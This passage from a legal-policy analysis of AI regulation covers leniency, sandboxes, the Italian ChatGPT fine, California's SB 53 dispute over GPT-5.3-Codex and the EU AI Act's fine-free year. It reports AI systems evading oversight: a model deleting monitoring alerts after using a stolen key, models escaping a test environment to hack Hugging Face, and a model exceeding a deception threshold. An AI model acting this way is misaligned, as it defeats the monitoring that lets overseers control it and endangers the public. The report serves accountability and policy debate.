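where r is the reduced fine, p the chance of detection, F the full fine and L the other costs of reporting. At a reduced fine of just under €2 million, the developer still loses almost €10 million in total, so it has about as much reason to be careful as before. More of the money simply goes elsewhere.

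This calculation assumes that the lawsuits follow only from a report. If they also followed when the regulator detected the breach, silence would cost another 20% of €8 million, or €1.6 million, and any reduced fine below €3.6 million would be enough.

Unclear law weakens the incentive to report. Suppose the developer's lawyers think there is only a 50% chance that skipping the test was a breach. The expected fine for staying silent then falls to 20% × 50% × €50 million, or €5 million. If reporting would still lead to €8 million in costs from lawsuits and inquiries, even a complete waiver of the fine won't persuade the developer to report. Regulators may therefore find reports hardest to obtain in the early years of a technology, when they most need them.

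Regulators could instead reduce the other risks of cooperating, by keeping reports confidential or promising not to use them as evidence. Judge Bibas complained that the SEC used Coinbase's own screening questionnaire against it, which shows why a company might want such a promise. But secrecy can prevent people from learning that a model harmed them, which shifts part of the burden of cooperation onto victims.

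Raising the chance of detection has no such drawback. If the chance is 40%, silence in the original example has an expected cost of €20 million. Even if reporting leads to €8 million in other costs, the regulator can charge a developer that reports up to €12 million without making silence the cheaper option. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission had launched a confidential whistleblower tool and reserved the right to interview companies' staff. A developer whose engineers might contact the Commission has a good reason to report first.

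The model assumes that companies know these odds and respond to them. Real companies may not, and most of the evidence on whether they do comes from older fields such as aviation.

### Sandboxes, cure periods and delayed fines

Lawmakers in the EU, Texas and South Korea have all spared some conduct from penalties, but they ask for very different things in return.

The EU uses regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under official supervision for a limited time. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one for financial technology in 2016, on a model borrowed from clinical trials, according to Ahern (*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, 2025). Under the current text of Article 57 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), authorities may not fine a company for breaching the Act if it keeps to an agreed plan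 and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws, such as privacy law, only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance.

The company remains liable for damage to third parties. Supervisors can still order corrections, and can suspend the testing if nobody can reduce a significant risk.

A sandbox would not have helped with the January release, because it covers the period before a product goes on the market. It is also doubtful whether the protection covers frontier models themselves. Article 57 refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, while the duties the AI Office enforces against frontier developers mostly concern the underlying models.

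Ahern gives several reasons why companies may stay out of the testing programme. Authorities can't relax the rules during the test, and companies worry about confidentiality. Finishing the programme also doesn't create a legal presumption that the product complies, although the company gets a report that other authorities must take "positively into account".

Legislators kept the protection from fines unchanged when they amended the AI Act in 2026. The amending regulation, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running. It also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, including for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Smaller companies would get priority in the EU-level sandbox.

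Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires the state's attorney general to notify any company the law covers of a suspected violation and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general can't sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. The company then avoids a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation. Incurable violations still carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

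The Texas law also contains a defence for companies that discover their own violations. A company can qualify by finding the problem through testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave. It can also qualify by finding the problem through internal review, if it substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for generative AI.

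These provisions reward repair and testing, but they give a company little reason to tell the state anything. A company with a curable breach can stay silent until the attorney general's letter arrives, then fix the problem and avoid a fine. The defence doesn't require a report either. The December developer probably wouldn't need these provisions, because it skipped a test, whereas the Texas law mainly prohibits AI built or used for a harmful purpose, such as encouraging crime or self-harm.

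South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the science ministry said it would hold off fines for at least a year. The delay benefits every company under the act, whether or not it cooperates. The fines are at most 30 million won, about $20,000, for breaches such as not telling users that a service relies on generative AI. Companies must still meet their duties under the act during the delay. The ministry may also investigate exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations, and people who suffer harm can still sue under ordinary law.

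The Korean delay gives companies time to learn their duties, which is a good reason for a grace period, a fixed period in which a duty applies without penalties. The AI Act's year without fines served a similar purpose for frontier developers. But a ministry that has promised the delay to everyone can't offer it again in exchange for an incident report, and a $20,000 fine would hardly matter to a frontier developer.

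Of these arrangements, the European sandbox is closest to the bargain that defenders of forbearance want, because a company has to show the authorities its work before they spare it a penalty. It also covers the fewest companies. A version for frontier developers would need to include models already on the market and reward companies for volunteering what they know about those models.

### Rivals who waited

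Forbearance can easily become impunity, because officials who talk to the same few companies every month may come to see problems as the companies do, or hope to work for them one day. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage corruption. They proposed giving citizens' groups a real role in regulation, and Braithwaite still argues in *Responsive regulation* that without third parties "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power".

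A compliance dialogue normally involves only the AI Office and the developer. Uuk reports that in November the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected a co-chair from a civil society group and heard about the office's enforcement work. Hearing about enforcement afterwards gives the forum much less influence than taking part in it would. Publishing each decision to waive a penalty, with the reasons and a summary of what the company disclosed, would at least let outsiders object.

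Publishing the general part of each answer officials give would also help with unequal access, because competitors could learn it without a meeting. A large developer can send lawyers to Brussels to find out how officials read a vague duty, while a start-up has to guess. Sandboxes have a similar problem, even though they give small companies priority. Ahern describes them as highly resource-intensive and helpful to "the chosen few", and suggests that companies might shop around for the most convenient national version. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

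A rival that waited has a complaint that is harder to answer. Suppose it ran the hacking test and is €18 million worse off, including the sales it lost during the delay. The regulator then forgives the developer that released first.

A properly set discount is less unfair than it looks. The early developer already expected to lose only €10 million by staying silent, and it loses nearly as much by reporting. The rival is at a disadvantage because the regulator detects so few breaches, and the discount adds very little to that disadvantage. If the chance of detection were 40%, the early developer could expect to lose about €20 million whether or not it reported, and waiting would have been cheaper.

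A full amnesty, by contrast, lets the early developer keep the whole €18 million, less whatever it pays in lawsuits, and gives the rival a reason not to wait next time. In a market where being two weeks early matters, customer trust and the other benefits of being careful that defenders can cite are a weak consolation. It seems fairer to forgive an early developer's misjudgement of an unclear rule than to forgive a decision to skip a test that its competitors were already running.

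### The call for full enforcement

In November 2026 three policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, which is made up of the leaders of EU member states. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, the letter argues that systemic risk changed drastically during the year because new models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems that had escaped control attacked European computer systems. It calls on the Commission to follow its requests for information with all its other powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market and imposing fines.

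The groups have reasons to distrust gentler methods. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a voluntary pledge on AI safety promoted by France's president, Emmanuel Macron, CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The letter also points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things like computing power and test results.

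Much of this is compatible with *Responsive Regulation*. The letter describes measures that escalate from questions, and Ayres and Braithwaite would agree that the questions work better when a recall or a fine might follow. Supporters of forbearance and the signatories differ over when to escalate. Someone who favours forbearance would wait for a company to refuse, mislead or repeat the conduct, while the signatories can reasonably reply that a few of this year's incidents were already serious enough. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) shows that by October the press, too, was treating the incidents as a test of whether the Commission would act.

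The AI Office doesn't depend entirely on goodwill for information, though defenders of forbearance warn that early fines would stop developers from volunteering it. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, the office can demand technical documentation and model reports, commission independent evaluations, and back its requests with fines. A developer that doesn't respond to a request risks a penalty for that alone.

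However, compulsory powers work best for an office that knows what to ask, and a small team can easily fail to ask about a near miss it has never heard of. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff just before the fines became available, and Fortune reported plans for 38 more people to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced, says few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and cites Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted that by October critics within the EU were complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement.

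The shortage of staff supports both sides of the argument. It makes voluntary reports more valuable, but it also makes companies that stay silent less likely to be caught, so the regulator has to offer a larger reduction in penalties to get reports. The letter's request for people who can check companies' claims may therefore matter more than its request for fines. With better checking, the regulator could impose larger penalties for past breaches and still receive reports.

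A regulator can also waive the penalty for the January release and still punish the developer for lying about it. Suppose the AI Office asked in October whether the developer had tested the model for hacking, and the developer gave a false answer. The AI Act allows a separate fine for incorrect information, and nobody could plead that this duty was unclear. Such a fine would protect the exchange of leniency for cooperation, because a waiver is worth granting only if the regulator can believe the company's account.

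## Was the rule really unclear? ChatGPT in Italy and GPT-5.3-Codex in California

A developer accused of an unlawful release will often reply that the law was unclear, and it has a reason to say so even if it knew what the law meant. A regulator therefore needs a way to tell whether the reply is honest. It also has to decide who should bear the harm when the law really was unclear, because a developer's honest mistake can still leave other people worse off.

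Two disputes about OpenAI raise these questions. Italy's privacy authority fined the company over the launch of ChatGPT, using a law written years before ChatGPT existed. In California, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking a safety rule the company had written for itself.

### The Italian fine

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault exposed some users' data to other users, and at the end of the month the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, imposed an emergency ban on the service. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and added age checks. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations.

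The Garante began formal proceedings in January 2024. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign across Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. The Court of Rome suspended this decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had reached a final decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) about the period when generative AI first reached the public.

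### Five allegations, some much clearer than others

*Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026), by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists five breaches that the Garante alleged. OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that the rules behind two of them were unclear.

One was a failure to report the March data breach. Article 33 of the GDPR normally requires a company to notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach. This duty had applied to all kinds of companies since 2018, and it doesn't depend on how a language model works. The Garante also alleged that OpenAI had not run an information campaign it had earlier ordered. A company can challenge an order it disagrees with, but it can hardly claim that it wasn't told what to do.

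The rule behind the allegation about OpenAI's privacy policy was nearly as clear. Article 13 lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data, including why it is using the data and on what legal ground. OpenAI clearly had to give users some explanation of training, though it could have argued about how much detail was required.

Age checks are a harder case. The Garante relied on Articles 24 and 25, which require "appropriate" technical and organisational measures but don't mention age verification. A free chatbot that can talk about anything will obviously attract children, so OpenAI could foresee that it had to protect them somehow, but it was less clear that it had to verify ages. The developer in the December case faced the same kind of doubt about the hacking test.

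The law was least clear on the allegation that OpenAI had no legal ground for training its models on personal data. The GDPR offers six grounds. Asking for consent is impractical when the data comes from millions of web pages, so developers mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which a company can use unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. In 2022, no Europe-wide guidance explained how to weigh those interests for a language model. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities work together, set up a ChatGPT task force in April 2023, but its report in May 2024 gave only "preliminary views". The board's first proper guidance on training AI models came in December 2024. By then ChatGPT had been on the market for two years, and the Garante had already decided on the fine.

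Even so, part of this allegation concerned a settled duty. The Garante also cited Article 5(2), which requires a company to be able to show that it complies with the law, so it must choose a legal ground before it starts processing personal data and be ready to defend that choice. A Cross-Border Data Forum article suggested that the fine might be disproportionate, since it was almost as large as the €20 million fine Clearview AI received for mass biometric surveillance. But the article also said that OpenAI had not identified an adequate legal basis when it launched ChatGPT in Europe.

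If OpenAI had settled on legitimate interests as its legal basis in 2022 and written down its reasons, and a court later disagreed with them, it would have a strong claim that the law was unclear. If it never settled on any legal basis, it broke the law even on the reading most favourable to it, and the missing guidance would be a poor excuse.

### Why the court annulled the fine

The Court of Rome decided none of these points. OpenAI had raised ten objections to the fine, and the judges considered only the first, that the Garante had no power to impose it.

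Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with its main European establishment in one country answers to that country's authority for cross-border data processing. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment on 15 February 2024, about nine months before the Garante issued its fine.

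The Garante argued that the law in force when a breach occurred should determine who could punish it, and that it had jurisdiction until February 2024. It therefore sent Ireland the files on continuing breaches and kept those on finished ones. The court rejected this argument, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board that a pending case moves to the new lead authority. It saw no problem of retroactivity, because the facts had changed but the law had not. It also thought the Garante's approach would force an authority to decide whether a breach was finished, which is part of the merits, before it knew whether it could hear the case. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of jurisdiction in *Landgraf*, noting that a new rule about which tribunal hears a case can usually apply to earlier conduct.

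The annulment doesn't prove that the GDPR was too unclear to apply to ChatGPT. The judges made each side bear part of the legal costs because the issues were new, but those issues concerned jurisdiction. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the original allegations. In March the Garante said it could not yet decide whether to appeal, because the court hadn't released its reasons. In its June account, ADVANT Nctm mentioned no appeal and described the Italian chapter as closed "for now".

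Days earlier, a Luxembourg court annulled another large privacy fine, the €746 million that Amazon received in 2021 for its targeted advertising. That case is more useful on the question of fault. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality before setting the penalty. An Irish regulator that wanted to fine OpenAI would be wise to assess fault separately for each allegation, since OpenAI's defence would be strongest on training and weakest on the data breach.

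The uncertainty has so far done OpenAI very little harm. It changed its product in 2023, but it kept its models and has paid no fine in Italy. The people whose data it used still don't know whether it had the right to do so. ADVANT Nctm advises AI companies to treat their choice of European base, and how quickly they get it recognised, as a "strategic lever for risk management". Companies can therefore come to plan around a delay that began with a real legal question.

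### California makes companies keep their own promises

California took a different approach with SB 53, a law that came into force in January 2026. It applies in full to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

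The framework has to cover ten topics, including the risk that a model used inside the company will evade the systems meant to oversee it. But SB 53 lets the company decide what to promise on each. Legislators therefore didn't have to write technical rules, and a company can't complain that the legislature imposed an incomprehensible duty on it.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The bill originally allowed up to $10 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments reduced this maximum and added an exception for statements a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances.

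The exception appears in the subdivision on false and misleading statements, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. There is no equivalent for a company that fails to follow its framework. If OpenAI honestly misread its framework and then announced that it had complied, the announcement might be lawful while the failure remained a violation. Good faith could still reduce the penalty, because the amount depends on severity. OpenAI could also invoke the constitutional guarantee of fair notice.

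### The disputed safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table describes each level, the harm it could lead to and the safeguards OpenAI requires.

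For High cybersecurity, the table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. If it is also good at hacking, it could disable or escape the systems OpenAI uses to control it.

This entry in the table does not mention autonomy. But the column describing the risks introduces this danger with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. The dispute is over whether the autonomy condition also applies to the safeguards in the next column.

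There is a reasonable case that it does. The column of safeguards is headed "risk-specific", and elsewhere in the framework staff are told to work out how a harm could occur in a particular deployment and then choose safeguards that address it. If the harm requires autonomy and the model has none, there is nothing to guard against. But some neighbouring entries contain explicit conditions, such as "for external deployment", so the drafters evidently knew how to limit a safeguard when they wanted to.

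An appendix may reconcile the two readings. It lists several claims that OpenAI can establish to meet the misalignment standard, including that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously, with an evaluation as the suggested evidence. On that reading, a lack of autonomy would satisfy the framework, but OpenAI would have to demonstrate it. This seems to fit the whole document better than either of the simpler readings.

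### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published that day, says this was the first model the company had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't sure the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out. The model succeeded in 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with about 53% for its predecessor. In the report's introduction, OpenAI says it was "activating the associated safeguards".

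OpenAI qualifies this in a note much later in the report. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model required misalignment safeguards. It had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

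The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises, alleged that the release broke SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI had classified the model as High but failed to put the required safeguards in place. It doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

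OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said that indirect tests had found no long-range autonomy, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it. He wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

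The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has since acted against OpenAI over a later incident, in which two newer models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for evidence at the end of September. The state sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could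 endanger the public.

The department's summary of the lawsuit mentions neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor SB 53, so it doesn't address the Midas Project's complaint. Anyone pursuing that complaint would also have to prove that the *Preparedness Framework* was OpenAI's legally binding framework in February. The Midas Project assumed it was, and the reply that Nolan reported was about what the framework meant. Since May, OpenAI has named a different document as its framework under SB 53.

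### Who wrote the words

Judges have long read ambiguous contracts against the party that drafted them, and ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused. Both maxims resolve the ambiguity against the author of the text, who could have prevented it by writing more carefully and shouldn't gain from having failed to.

In Italy, this reasoning helps OpenAI. EU legislators wrote the GDPR's rules on the legal grounds for processing personal data, and OpenAI could not amend them. The authorities that interpret those rules did not explain how they applied to AI training until December 2024. In California, OpenAI wrote the disputed entry itself and could change it at any time. SB 53 gives a company 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification. OpenAI could have added a few words about autonomy in January, before it released the model, and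 defended the change in public.

One objection is that companies will promise less if every unclear promise counts against them, and this may already be happening. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, reports that Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 just before the statute took effect. The framework describes levels of risk but doesn't tie any binding safeguards to them, and Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy.

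OpenAI (2026) did something similar in May, when it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document focused on its legal obligations, and said that the older framework would still cover practices going beyond them. The new document contains nothing equivalent to the disputed safeguard. It promises measures "to mitigate systemic risks to acceptable levels", and a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove a breach of that promise.

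This is a drawback of enforcing promises that companies write themselves, but excusing ambiguity wouldn't remove it. A company would still face penalties for breaking its clear promises, and it would have another reason to make them unclear. Legislators could do more by setting a minimum that every framework must contain. Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a government regulator's supervision. The American policy writer Dean Ball has argued against prescribing much in legislation, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards.

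### Whether the company asked first

A company that is unsure what a rule means has a reason to ask before it acts, as Coinbase did when it petitioned the SEC for rules.

OpenAI could have done something similar in Europe. Article 36 of the GDPR requires companies to consult the authority before they start processing data if their assessment shows a high risk that they haven't reduced. An authority might well have had no good answer in 2022, but a developer that had asked about training data, explained its view and waited a reasonable time would have a much better plea than one that launched first.

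Meta's experience in Ireland suggests how much time a company can lose by waiting for guidance. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta agreed to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The authority asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, which became the guidance of December 2024. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way for people to object, and filters on the models' output. It had lost almost a year, a long time in this industry. A regulator that takes that long to answer can't reasonably treat every company that goes ahead as acting in bad faith.

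OpenAI has no such excuse in California. It could have clarified its own framework without anyone's permission, and the delay would have lasted only until its staff agreed on the wording of a sentence. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships, which would be a serious gap if OpenAI had been trying to interpret someone else's rule rather than its own.

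### How other people read the rule

AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's reading of the *Preparedness Framework* is useful evidence because he had nothing at stake and wrote before the dispute began. In April 2025, ten months before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, he wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear".

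This is the best evidence that the ambiguity was real. Stein-Perlman called the company "very untrustworthy" on AI safety and had no reason to invent a defence for it. Encode had sponsored the law and the Midas Project had made the accusation, so their certainty in February is weaker evidence. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also found the wording unambiguous, but they too were reading it after the argument had started.

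But Stein-Perlman's review also weakens OpenAI's position. If an outsider could spot the problem in a footnote soon after the framework came out, OpenAI, which has a Safety Advisory Group responsible for applying the rule, should have spotted it well before February 2026. Even if the ambiguity is genuine, it may still be OpenAI's fault.

The behaviour of other companies is harder to interpret. For a general law such as the GDPR, it can show what a careful business thought the law required. But if every AI developer trained on personal data from the web, they might all have read the law the same way, or none of them might have read it. The other European authorities' investigations suggest that OpenAI's practices looked doubtful to many regulators in 2023. Their failure to reach a final decision is weaker evidence that the law was unclear, because the move to Ireland may explain it.

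Each company writes its own framework, so other companies' conduct is almost no help in working out what one framework's words mean. It does show how common convenient readings are. According to Gallagher, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The 50% figure was clear, so xAI argued about the rule's scope, saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

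Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said that strict commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, a regulator should be more suspicious of a reading of the rule that depends on a model lacking some ability when the company itself decides whether the model has it.

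### When the company adopted its reading

A company's interpretation of a rule is much more credible if the company wrote it down and followed it before anyone complained than if its lawyers found it afterwards. OpenAI does fairly well by this standard. It published its interpretation on the day of the release, five days before the press reported the Midas Project's allegation. OpenAI also drew attention to the problem, in a public document that its critics were certain to read.

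However, release day is late to state the interpretation if OpenAI needed it to release the model or to use the model widely among its own staff. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model for which the disputed safeguard mattered, so no earlier practice shows how OpenAI understood it. The company's internal records might, and an attorney general could ask for them. Under its framework, OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and the reasons for them. The claim that the rule was ambiguous is probably sincere if those records show that staff assumed from the start that autonomy was a condition, and probably insincere if they show that staff were planning the safeguards until these threatened to delay the launch.

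### Whether the excuse works on its own terms

A regulator can also accept the company's reading of the rule and check whether it met that reading. On OpenAI's account, it could skip the misalignment safeguards if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. But OpenAI admitted in the same report that it had no robust way to test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks that a model performs by typing commands.

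The rest of the report contains evidence on both sides. The security company Irregular gave the model challenges that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, and the model solved none. But OpenAI thought its own simulated attacks suggested improved autonomy over long tasks. In one exercise, the model found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts its attack had set off. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned that its results might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do.

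This evidence doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it makes it hard to say that OpenAI had ruled it out. In the same report, OpenAI was much more cautious about hacking ability, treating the model as High because it could not rule out that possibility. For autonomy, it treated a lack of firm evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have applied them under either reading of the framework.

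OpenAI had begun monitoring its staff's use of such models five months earlier, but reviewed that use only afterwards. It acknowledged that this would not be enough for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. A penalty for the February release would therefore be easier to justify by the company's failure to establish that the model lacked autonomy than by the claim that OpenAI's interpretation was absurd.

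The July incident made this interpretation less useful to OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that the models that hacked Hugging Face had apparently operated independently for days. For models like those, the framework seems to require misalignment safeguards whether or not autonomy is a condition. The incident doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, and it would be unfair to judge that release by what its successors did five months later.

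A new argument about the framework's wording also arose in July. Several experts told Nolan that the models had reached "Critical", the highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One route to that level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, believed that the models had met the threshold on a plain reading. But he conceded that the phrase was open to dispute, because it wasn't clear that the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI could cite this concession with some force, because Johnston had rejected its plea in February.

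## What the European Union's year without fines promised developers

Unlike OpenAI in California, which had to defend its own words, developers in the EU can quote their regulator's. For a year, the AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, but the European Commission could not fine them for breaches. Around the start of that year, the Commission published several statements about companies that were not yet fully complying, including one that comes close to an amnesty. A developer facing a fine for a release in January 2026 would quote that statement.

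### Three release dates

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold for training compute.

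The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

| Model first sold in the EU | Developer must comply | Commission can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | by 2 August 2027 | from 2 August 2027 |
| January 2026 | from release | from 2 August 2026 |
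| September 2026 | from release | from release |

Suppose each of these models went on sale without the hacking test, and that the duty to evaluate an advanced model includes such a test. The developer of the June 2025 model has not broken the AI Act so far. According to LexBlog, the rules become enforceable for existing models only in August 2027. Even then, the Commission has said that developers of older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn data where this is impossible or where retrieving the training information would be a disproportionate burden. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that developers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

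A model released on 1 August 2025 has two years longer to comply than one released the next day. The later deadline, in August 2027, may also cover updates to older models. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers apply it to those models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so a developer could argue that it covers a January 2026 update built on a June 2025 model without another large training run.

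A wholly new model released in January 2026 gets no such delay. Some of its duties applied immediately, including publishing a training summary. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a provider must do this when it places a new model on the market. But if the developer had refused, the Commission could only have tried to persuade it. The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative". The developer of the September 2026 model cannot make a comparable argument, because both the duties and the fines applied on the day of release.

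The January model is therefore the disputed one. Its developer can argue that the Commission promised not to hold the first year against it. Even without such a promise, the developer can argue that the law did not yet provide for a fine.

### When EU law holds an authority to its word

The developer's argument from the Commission's promise is a plea of legitimate expectation. The EU's courts require three things before they accept one:

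- An authorised and reliable source within the EU's institutions gave the company precise, unconditional and consistent assurances.
- The company could reasonably rely on them.
- The assurances were in line with the applicable law.

Most of the friendly remarks regulators make are too vague to meet the requirement of precision. In its guidelines, the Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", which indicates its general attitude but not whether a developer will be fined. Courts judge whether reliance was reasonable by considering what a prudent and well-informed business would have expected, so a company can't rely on the most comforting sentence and ignore the one after it.

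An assurance must accord with the law, so officials cannot use one to rewrite a statute. If an official had told developers that the AI Act's duties would not bind them until August 2026, nobody could have relied on it, because the Act itself set an earlier date. A promise not to impose fines is easier to defend. Under Article 101 the Commission "may" fine a provider, so it has a choice and can presumably say in advance how it will choose.

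Companies have often argued that past leniency amounts to a promise. The main authority against this argument is the European Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), which concerned a cartel run in the 1990s by makers of insulated pipes for district heating. After the cartel ended, the Commission published a new method for calculating fines and applied it to the companies, which argued that they had been entitled to expect fines at the old level.

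The judges disagreed, holding that businesses cannot have a legitimate expectation that a situation will stay the same if the Commission has the discretion to change it. Competition policy only works if the Commission can raise fines when it needs to, and the companies could reasonably have foreseen that it would. Even those that had cooperated under the Commission's published leniency policy could expect only the percentage reduction it offered. They had no right to a particular fine or to the old method of calculating it.

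An AI developer would therefore be unwise to read much into a year of friendly meetings or a small first fine on another company. But the pipe makers were complaining about the size of their fines. A regulation had provided for fines for as long as the cartel operated, and the Court allowed the Commission to raise them only within that regulation's limits. The judgment is weaker authority for fining conduct that took place before the power to fine applied.

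Part of the judgment also helps developers. The Court said that when an institution publishes rules of conduct for businesses and announces that it will apply them, it limits its own discretion. If it then departs from those rules, it may breach the principle of equal treatment or a legitimate expectation. The Commission describes its AI guidelines as not legally binding, and they can't bind a court that reads the Act differently. But after *Dansk Rørindustri*, they may still bind the Commission. It is less certain that the more informal question-and-answer pages on its website, one of which contains the boldest promise, would do so.

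### England and the United States

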